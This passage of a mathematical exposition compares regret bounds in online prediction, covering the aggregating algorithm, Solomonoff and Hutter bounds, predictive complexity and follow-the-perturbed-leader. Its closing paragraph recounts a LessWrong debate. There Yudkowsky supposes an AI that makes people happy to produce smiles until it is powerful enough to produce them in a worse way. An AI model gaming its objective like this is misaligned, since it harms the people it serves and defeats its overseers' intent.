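No function of the average alone closes this gap. If both experts in the example predicted 0.1, the average would again be 0.1, but the third step would permit only that prediction. The function would have to return 0.1 in this case and at least 0.133 in the original one, although the average is the same in both. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, use a similar pair of cases to show that the algorithm needs more information than the average contains.

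Exp-concavity also depends on how we label the predictions, since relabelling them can make a concave function non-concave, whereas mixability depends only on which pairs of losses are available. Kalnishkan's *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity* (2002) shows that if the outcomes are two numbers $A$ and $B$ instead of 0 and 1, the constant for square loss becomes $2/(B-A)^2$. Doubling the distance between the outcomes therefore makes the regret bound four times as large.

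Absolute loss is not mixable for any $\eta$. Its points are $(e^{-\eta p},\, e^{-\eta(1-p)})$, whose coordinates multiply to $e^{-\eta}$, so the curve is part of a hyperbola and bends inward. If two experts have equal weight and one predicts 0 while the other predicts 1, the pseudo-loss with $\eta = 1$ is 0.38 for either outcome. But any prediction $p$ has losses $p$ and $1-p$ under the two outcomes. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A smaller $\eta$ raises the pseudo-loss towards 0.5 without reaching it.

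The aggregating algorithm can still run if we multiply the pseudo-losses by a factor $c(\eta)$ just large enough for the third step to succeed. The bound becomes

$$L_n \le c(\eta)\left(L_{i,n} + \frac{k_i}{\eta}\right), \qquad c(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}} \text{ for absolute loss.}$$

With $\eta = 1$ the factor is 1.32, and with $\eta = 0.1$ it is 1.026, but the complexity term is then about ten times $k_i$. If the predictor must answer 0 or 1, the factor doubles and the algorithm becomes Weighted Majority. Setting $\eta = \ln 2$ gives the factor 2.41 in Littlestone and Warmuth's bound.

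Vovk proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, if any algorithm guarantees $L_n \le c\,L_{i,n} + a \ln N$ for every pool of $N$ experts and every sequence, then the aggregating algorithm with a suitable $\eta$ guarantees it too. A bound with $c = 1$ and no term in $n$ is therefore possible exactly when the loss is mixable.

A calculation based on the lower-bound argument of Haussler and colleagues shows why square and absolute loss differ. Let the data be $n$ fair coin flips, and let each of $N$ experts predict $\frac12 + \varepsilon$ or $\frac12 - \varepsilon$ at random at every step. No predictor can have an expected square loss below $n/4$. Each expert's expected loss is $\varepsilon^2 n$ higher than that, but the luckiest of many experts gains about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2n\ln N}$ by chance. The gain minus the extra loss is greatest at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$, where it equals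 $\frac12 \ln N$. This matches the aggregating algorithm's upper bound, so the constant 2 is the best possible for large pools and long sequences. Under absolute loss, every prediction has the same expected loss on a fair coin, so the extra loss $\varepsilon^2 n$ disappears. The luckiest expert's lead and the regret then grow like $\sqrt n$.

### Solomonoff's constant from square loss

Now let the experts be the computable distributions $\nu$, each predicting its own probability $\nu(1 \mid x_{<t})$, with prior weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. (These may sum to less than 1, but rescaling only raises them.) Under square loss, the aggregating algorithm's regret against $\nu$ is at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\nu)$ on every sequence, or 34.7 when $K(\nu)$ is 100 bits. Solomonoff's theorem has the same bound, but for a different quantity.

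Suppose next that the data come from $\mu$, which is one of the experts. If the true probability of a 1 is $\mu_t$, a prediction $p_t$ has expected square loss

$$(p_t - \mu_t)^2 + \mu_t(1-\mu_t).$$

The second term is the expected loss of $\mu$ itself, so the expected regret against $\mu$ at each step is exactly the squared error. Averaging the regret bound over sequences drawn from $\mu$ gives

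$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(p_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

This is Solomonoff's bound with the same constant, but the predictor is not $\xi$, and the proof uses neither relative entropy nor Pinsker's inequality. The constants agree because both are determined by the same comparison between log loss and square loss. Near a true probability $q$, a small error $\varepsilon$ raises the expected log loss by about $\varepsilon^2/(2q(1-q))$ and the expected square loss by $\varepsilon^2$. The ratio of the first increase to the second is smallest at $q = \frac12$, where it is 2. This is the constant in Pinsker's inequality. It is also the largest $\eta$ for which square loss is mixable, by a formula in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015).

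The mixture $\xi$ weights the experts by their log loss, whereas the aggregating algorithm here weights them by their square loss. Both predictors have small squared error when the data come from some $\mu$ in the class, but on arbitrary sequences the mixture's guarantee covers only log loss.

A Bayesian mixture of two experts can have small regret under log loss and large regret under square loss. Suppose one expert is certain of a 1 at every step, the other always gives it probability $\frac12$, and they start with equal weight. The sequence is a single 0 followed by 1s. After the first symbol, the certain expert has infinite log loss, and Bayes' rule permanently reduces its weight to zero. The mixture then predicts $\frac12$ forever and loses $\frac14$ per step under square loss, or about 2,500 over 10,000 steps. The certain expert's total square loss is 1. Under log loss, the mixture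 stays within its bound, losing only $\ln 2$ more than the cautious expert. The aggregating algorithm for square loss loses at most 0.35 more than either expert. The universal mixture would soon predict this sequence well, because its class contains a program for it, but dominance by itself gives no bound on square-loss regret.

### Predictive complexity

Under log loss, the code length $-\log_2 \xi(x)$ measures how hard a sequence $x$ is to predict, because dominance limits how far any computable predictor's loss can fall below it. Vovk's *predictive complexity* extends this measure to other losses.

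Predictive complexity can't be defined as the loss of the best computable predictor, because no such predictor exists. Against any computable predictor, an adversary can pick the less probable symbol at each step, which gives the predictor a square loss of at least $\frac14$ per step. The resulting sequence is computable, so some other computable predictor has no loss on it. A program may only be able to approximate the prediction, so Kalnishkan's survey *Predictive Complexity for Games with Finite Outcome Spaces* uses a version of the argument that allows for this and still gives a loss of $\frac1{16}$ per step.

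Vovk's solution was to enlarge the class of competitors. A *superloss process* is a function $L$ on finite sequences that is 0 on the empty sequence. After every past $x$, there must be a prediction $p$ such that appending $y$ raises $L$ by at least $\ell(p,y)$, for both values of $y$. If the increases always equal $\ell(p,y)$, $L$ is the total loss of an actual predictor. $L$ need not be computable, but some program must produce upper bounds that decrease towards $L(x)$, though it need not indicate how close they are. Predictive complexity, written $\mathrm{PC}(x)$ here, is a superloss process of this kind that exceeds any other by at most a constant independent of $x$. In *How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?*, Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin describe it as the loss of "a universal prediction algorithm working infinitely long".

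For a mixable loss, the aggregating algorithm's formula provides such a process. A program can list all the superloss processes $L_1, L_2, \dots$ that have computable upper bounds, and we can pool them with weights $2^{-j}$:

$$\mathrm{PC}(x) = -\frac1\eta \ln \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} 2^{-j} e^{-\eta L_j(x)}.$$

Mixability ensures that the result is again a superloss process, and keeping only the $j$-th term gives $\mathrm{PC}(x) \le L_j(x) + j\ln 2/\eta$. For log loss, the condition on a superloss process becomes $e^{-L(x0)} + e^{-L(x1)} \le e^{-L(x)}$. The universal mixture before Solomonoff's rescaling meets this condition, and its negative logarithm equals predictive complexity under log loss up to a constant.

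The formula does not yield a computable predictor, because the upper bounds on the $L_j$ may keep falling and no program can determine when they have settled. The same construction gives a universal strategy for any class of predictors that a program can list, but Kalnishkan points out that no program can list exactly the computable ones. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) constructs a "superpredictor" for a smaller benchmark under expected zero-one loss. The benchmark consists of the predictors that use only primitive recursion (roughly, loops whose length is fixed before they start).

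On many sequences a computable predictor does reach the limit. If $\mu$ is computable, then on almost every sequence drawn from $\mu$, the log loss of $\mu$ stays within a constant of predictive complexity. Vovk proved that whenever a computable predictor achieves this under log loss on some sequence, it also does so under square loss and every other computable, proper, mixable loss. (A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimises its expectation.)

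A bounded total square loss does not guarantee a bounded log loss. Suppose every symbol is 0 and a predictor assigns probability $(t+1)^{-0.6}$ to a 1 at step $t$. Its total square loss never exceeds 4.6, but its log loss grows in proportion to $n^{0.4}$. Vovk concludes that log loss is the most selective of these measures and recommends it for comparing prediction algorithms. The difference comes entirely from predictions near 0 and 1. If all predictions are restricted to between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, the same predictors are optimal for a sequence under all smooth losses of this kind.

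*A Criterion for the Existence of Predictive Complexity for Binary Games* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2004) shows that, for binary outcomes, predictive complexity exists exactly when the loss is mixable. Absolute loss has only a weaker version, in which a multiple of $\sqrt n$ replaces the additive constant in the definition. If predictions must be 0 or 1 and the loss counts errors, even a version with an additive term that grows more slowly than $n$ does not exist. After every past, one of the two possible next symbols raises a superloss process by at least 1, so for each $n$ some sequence of length $n$ has complexity at least $n$. One of the two constant predictors makes at most $n/2$ errors on that sequence, so the complexity exceeds that predictor's loss by at least $n/2$.

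## How do the bounds compare for errors and other bounded losses?

The error count is not a mixable loss, so no algorithm can keep its regret below a fixed multiple of complexity on every sequence. Assuming that some $\mu$ in the class generates the data still does not give a constant bound, but it limits the excess loss to roughly the square root of the loss of the predictor that knows $\mu$.

### Hutter's bound

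Let the loss be any function of action and symbol with values between 0 and 1. At each step, the universal predictor takes the action with the smallest expected loss according to $\xi$. Suppose taking an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while taking sunglasses gives 0 and 1. The predictor takes the umbrella whenever $\xi$ gives rain a probability above 1/8. A different loss function changes this threshold but does not change $\xi$ or its weights, whereas the aggregating algorithm needs new weights for each loss function.

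Write $L$ for the expected total loss of the predictor that knows $\mu$, and $k = K(\mu)\ln 2$. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves that

$$\text{expected excess loss} \;\le\; k + \sqrt{4Lk + k^2} \;\le\; 2k + 2\sqrt{Lk}.$$

For $K(\mu) = 100$ bits and $L = 10{,}000$, the two expressions come to 1,736 and 1,804. If the informed predictor's total loss stays finite, so does the universal predictor's. If the informed predictor's loss grows without limit, the ratio of the two losses tends to 1.

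The square root comes from steps with nearly even odds, as a short proof for binary errors shows. Suppose the likelier bit has true probability $\frac12 + \delta$, but $\xi$ favours the other bit. Choosing the less likely bit raises the chance of an error by $2\delta$. Here $\xi$ must be off by at least $\delta$ on both symbols, which adds at least $2\delta^2$ to the sum of squared errors $S_n$. When $\delta$ is small, this minimum is small relative to the extra chance of an error. If $Q$ is the expected number of steps where the two predictors choose different bits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total excess to $\sqrt{2QS_n}$. Exactly one predictor errs on each of these steps, so $Q$ is at most the sum of their expected errors. Substituting this, solving the quadratic inequality and using $S_n \le k$ gives the bound.

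For errors, Hutter shows that the first of the two expressions cannot be improved in general, because for every predictor there is a class containing a source that essentially attains the bound. For other losses, the proof needs relative entropy because squared error can be too small to bound the extra loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for predicting 0 when a 1 occurs, and only 0.1 for predicting 1 when a 0 occurs. Two equally weighted candidates give a 1 the probabilities 0 and 0.2, and the first candidate is true. The mixture gives a 1 probability 0.1, so predicting 1 minimizes the expected loss under the mixture, and the actual loss is 0.1. A bound of twice the squared error would allow only 0.04.

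### Deterministic sequences

If $\mu$ gives probability 1 to a single computable sequence, the informed predictor never errs, and the general bound allows 139 errors when $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits. A direct argument lowers this to 100. When the predictor picks the more probable symbol and errs, $\xi$ gave the actual symbol a probability of at most $\frac12$. Each error therefore at least halves the probability $\xi$ assigns to the sequence so far, and correct guesses cannot raise it. By dominance, this probability never falls below $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so there are at most $K(\mu)$ errors.

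This is the halving argument for 1,024 experts, except that it tracks total weight instead of the number of experts. Hutter also gives classes of $N$ equally weighted sequences in which some sequence forces $\log_2 N$ errors, so the bound is sharp.

### Sequences that no source in the class explains

Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked a mailing list whether the universal predictor also performs nearly as well as every computable rule on every sequence, rather than only in expectation under $\mu$. Tor Lattimore replied that no deterministic predictor of bits can do this, because an adversary can make it wrong at every step, while one of the two constant rules errs at most half the time.

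Ebtekar then worked out what $\xi$ does on such a sequence, which is never computable. At each step, $\xi$ gives the actual symbol probability at most $\frac12$, so $\xi(x_{1:n}) \le 2^{-n}$. The mixture also contains the fair coin, so if the coin's program has $c$ bits, dominance gives $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge 2^{-c-n}$. The log loss of $\xi$ is therefore at least one bit at every step, but its total over $n$ steps is at most $n + c$ bits. The excess over one bit per step must shrink to zero, so the probabilities tend to $\frac12$. With $c = 10$, $\xi$ can give the actual symbol probability less than 0.4 on at most 31 steps.

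$\xi$ assigns each bit of the sequence a probability close to 1/2, as it would for fair coin flips, and its log-loss guarantee still holds. That guarantee gives no useful bound on errors here, because the predictor guesses the more probable bit even when its probability is only 0.5001, and the guess is always wrong.

One remedy is to randomise the predictions. Predicting 1 with probability $\xi(1 \mid x_{<t})$ would reduce the expected errors on this sequence to about $n/2$, but on a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, it errs 18% of the time, compared with 10% for always predicting 1. The random choice has to depend on the experts' past losses.

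The other remedy is a convex loss together with a convex prediction space, in which any average of allowed predictions is also allowed. As Hutter replied in Ebtekar's thread, randomisation is then unnecessary, because the weighted average of the experts' predictions loses no more than a randomly chosen expert does on average. The algorithm still has to change, because under absolute loss the prediction with the smallest $\xi$-expected loss is 0 or 1 unless the odds are exactly even. $\xi$ would therefore lose 1 at every step even if it were allowed to predict any number in between.

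### Follow the perturbed leader

Always following the expert with the smallest total loss so far can do much worse than every expert, even when there are only two. Suppose one expert's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the other's are ½, 0, 1, 0, …. From the second step on, the current leader always loses 1, while each expert loses only about half the time. With infinitely many experts, there may be no expert with the smallest total to follow.

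Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, repair both faults with a method that goes back to Hannan. At each step FPL follows the expert that minimises

$$L_{i,t-1} + \frac{k_i - q_i}{\eta_t},$$

where $q_i$ is random noise that exceeds $a$ with probability $e^{-a}$. The complexity $k_i$ keeps the infinitely many later experts from crowding out the early ones, and the noise stops the choice from flipping predictably.

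To see how much noise is right, imagine a predictor that uses the same rule but already knows the losses of the current step. Hutter and Poland show that its expected total loss is at most $L_{i,n} + k_i/\eta$ for every expert $i$. The real predictor lacks one step of losses. That step can shift an expert's score by at most 1, which has the same effect as shifting its noise by $\eta$. Exponential noise clears a threshold raised by $\eta$ with $e^{-\eta}$ times the original probability, so the real predictor's chance of choosing any expert is at most $e^{\eta}$ times the imaginary one's. If $\ell$ is the expected total loss of FPL, it follows that

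$$\ell \;\le\; L_{i,n} + \frac{k_i}{\eta} + \eta\,\ell.$$

More noise (a smaller $\eta$) makes the choice steadier but lets FPL stray further from the best expert. The best compromise for expert $i$ is $\eta = \sqrt{k_i/\ell}$, which would put $k_i$ under a square root. But nobody knows in advance which expert will matter, and every expert shares the same $\eta$. Hutter and Poland therefore set the rate from FPL's own expected loss so far, $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{2(\ell_{<t}+1)}$, and obtain

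$$\ell \;\le\; L_i + (k_i+1)\sqrt{2(L_i+1)} + 2(k_i+1)^2,$$

with $L_i$ short for $L_{i,n}$. For an expert of 100 bits with a loss of 10,000, the excess is about 19,800. The predictor's total may then reach 29,800, so the bound is empty for any sequence shorter than that.

Adding a second level of FPL brings $k_i$ inside the root. Each group contains the experts whose complexity rounds up to the same whole number $m$, and a separate FPL runs in each group with a learning rate suited to $m$. Another FPL uses these groups as its experts and gives group $m$ the complexity $\frac12 + 2\ln m$. This complexity grows slowly with $m$, so finding the right group adds little to the excess. The leading term of the excess becomes $2\sqrt{2L_ik_i}$, or about 2,350 in the example.

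The lower-order terms are not negligible at this size. For the version whose rate depends on the number of steps, Hutter and Poland's proof gives an excess of at most

$$\sqrt{n}\,\Big(2\sqrt{2(k_i+1)} + 2\ln(k_i+1) + \tfrac52\Big).$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ this is about 3,470, nearly half as much again as its leading term.

If FPL drew its noise only once, an adversary who sees its past choices could infer the noise and exploit it. Drawing fresh noise at every step prevents this, and the same bounds then hold against an adversary who adapts. It also makes the actual loss likely to be close to the expected loss. For example, if the expected loss is 12,000, the chance that the actual loss differs from it by 424 or more is below 1.4%.

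### What became of the conjectures

In 2005, Hutter and Poland thought that better algorithms would close the remaining gap between the two theories. They conjectured that Hedge, which picks experts at random with weights that decrease exponentially with past loss, could reach a leading constant of 2 while adapting its learning rate. They also conjectured that a bound with a $\sqrt{L_ik_i}$ term could be reached without a hierarchy of experts, and suggested giving each expert its own learning rate.

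For equal weights, AdaHedge, a self-tuning form of Hedge that Steven de Rooij and colleagues published in 2014, has a regret bound with leading term $2\sqrt{L\ln N}$. Squint, which Wouter Koolen and Tim van Erven published in 2015, handles unequal weights without a hierarchy. It spreads each expert's weight over many learning rates, then shifts weight towards the combinations of expert and learning rate that perform well on the data.

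A simplified version of this idea has a short proof. Pair every expert $i$ with every rate $\eta = \frac12, \frac14, \frac18, \dots$, and give the pair a starting capital of $w_i\gamma_\eta$, where $\gamma_\eta = 1/(j(j+1))$ for $\eta = 2^{-j}$. All the capital together is at most 1. Let $r_{t,i}$ be the predictor's expected loss at step $t$ minus the loss of expert $i$. After each step, multiply the capital of the pair by $1 + \eta r_{t,i}$. At each step, choose expert $i$ with probability proportional to the sum of $\eta$ times capital over its pairs. With these probabilities the gains and losses of capital cancel exactly, so the total never changes and no pair can ever hold more than 1. Taking logarithms gives

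$$\sum_{t=1}^n \ln(1+\eta r_{t,i}) \;\le\; k_i + \ln\frac1{\gamma_\eta}.$$

The rest is algebra. The logarithm is at least $\eta r - c\,\eta^2r^2$, where $c$ is slightly more than $\frac12$ for small $\eta$. The squares $r_{t,i}^2$ add up to at most $R_i + 2L_i$, where $R_i$ is the regret, because expert $i$ can do worse than the predictor by no more than its own loss. Hence

$$R_i\,(1 - c\eta) \;\le\; 2c\eta L_i + \frac{k_i + \ln(1/\gamma_\eta)}{\eta} \qquad\text{for every } \eta \text{ in the list}.$$

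With the best $\eta$, the right-hand side is close to $2\sqrt{L_ik_i}$. If each rate in the list is half the previous one, the leading term increases by at most about 6%, and a finer list reduces this increase. In the example, $\eta = 1/16$ and $c = 0.522$ give a regret of at most 1,870 with every term included.

| Method | The guarantee covers | Excess loss for $L = 10{,}000$, $K = 100$ bits |
|---|---|---|
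| Universal mixture $\xi$ | The average over data from $\mu$ | 1,804 |
| Many learning rates per expert | Every sequence | 1,870 |
| FPL with two levels | Every sequence | 2,355 plus lower-order terms |
| FPL with one level | Every sequence | 19,833 |

In the mixture's row, $L$ is the average loss of the predictor that knows $\mu$, while in the other rows it is one expert's loss on the observed sequence. If one expert uses $\mu$ to make its predictions, averaging the bound of 1,870 over data from $\mu$ gives almost the same result as Hutter's theorem, much as under log loss.

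The conjectured rates are therefore attainable, though not necessarily by FPL with a single learning rate. Hutter and Poland also cite a lower bound by Vovk for arbitrary losses with a leading constant of $\sqrt2$, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Can the experts be all computable rules?

These bounds allow infinitely many experts, so the natural pool is the set of all computable prediction rules. As Kalnishkan pointed out, no program can list exactly these rules. If one could, a new rule could predict the opposite of the $t$-th listed rule at each step $t$. This new rule would be computable and produce a prediction at every step, but it would differ from every rule on the list.

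Alternatively, one can use Poland and Zeugmann's pool of all programs and assign a default decision to any program that never outputs one. Ebtekar suggests assigning the maximum loss in that case. Either convention makes the bounds meaningful, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a program that has not yet produced an output ever will.

FPL would also have to compare infinitely many scores at every step. To avoid this, Hutter and Poland let expert $i$ take part only from step $\tau_i$ onwards. The predictor may miss up to $\tau_i$ units of the expert's advantage before then, so choosing $\tau_i = k_i$ adds little to the bound. The pool is then finite at each step, but by step 70 it may contain as many as $2^{100}$ experts.

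Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, build a universal learner on this device. The learner sees only the loss of the expert it follows, and its actions may influence what happens next. For example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the learner's last move, a single round is not enough to judge a cooperative strategy. The learner therefore follows its chosen expert for longer and longer periods. Its average regret falls at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$, which Poland and Hutter say can be improved to nearly $t^{-1/3}$. At the slower rate, with a constant of 1, the average regret takes ten billion steps to fall to 0.1.

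Poland and Hutter report that a further construction makes the learner computable, and that it does almost as well as any computable strategy "in a certain sense". The claim needs some such qualification because every computable predictor, randomised or not, fails on some computable sequence that another computable rule predicts without error. A computable predictor can compete with all rules that answer within a prescribed time, but the rule that predicts this sequence then takes longer. The same limit applies to Solomonoff's mixture $\xi$, which is not computable.

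### Worst case or average?

Users of the web forum LessWrong disputed whether a guarantee for every sequence is worth having. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt (2014) argued that online learning with a suitable complexity penalty can compete with every Turing machine, even on uncomputable data. He presented this as an alternative to Solomonoff induction that coincides with Bayesian updating under log loss.

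Expected loss depends on the distribution used to compute it. One reader did not specify a distribution when objecting that regret bounds measure the wrong thing, on the grounds that we care about expected loss and a guarantee against adversarial data is only a convenient substitute.

The discussion also tested an alternating sequence, in which horses A and B take turns winning, one expert always backs A and the other always backs B. A bettor who follows the expert with more wins, and tosses a coin when they are tied, wins 25% of the bets. A bettor who halves an expert's weight after each error, and picks an expert at random in proportion to the weights, wins 41.7%. A milder penalty brings this close to the experts' own 50%. Critics replied that picking an expert blindly does just as well, and asked how often reality is arranged to make an algorithm fail. The defence was that the guarantee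 holds no matter how much more complicated reality is than the experts' models.

How much that protection raises the bound depends on how predictable the data are. At $L = 10{,}000$, the increase is less than 4%. For a computable sequence of 100 bits that some expert predicts perfectly, the bound is 228 expected errors for the algorithm with many learning rates and 100 for the mixture. The algorithm also still needs prior assumptions. If its pool of experts covers every possible pattern of $n$ outcomes, the pool is so large that the bound on average regret never shrinks. The bound becomes useful only when some good rule has a complexity well below $n$, so the choice of weights matters as much as the choice of prior does in Bayesian prediction.

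Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, doubted that guarantees based on past performance would hold when circumstances changed. His example was an AI that produces smiles by making people happy until it is powerful enough to produce them in some worse way. Steinhardt suggested letting such a system ask its programmers for a small fixed penalty. He also conceded that without any assumptions, any action might be disastrous, and that a Bayesian prior only gives this possibility a low probability. The bounds offer little protection here because they assume that no single loss exceeds 1. If one loss can be as large as $B$, the term $2k$ in Hutter's bound becomes $2kB$, and the terms in $k$ alone in the expert bounds grow in the same proportion. With $k$ at 100 bits, both kinds of guarantee allow more than a hundred losses of the maximum size.
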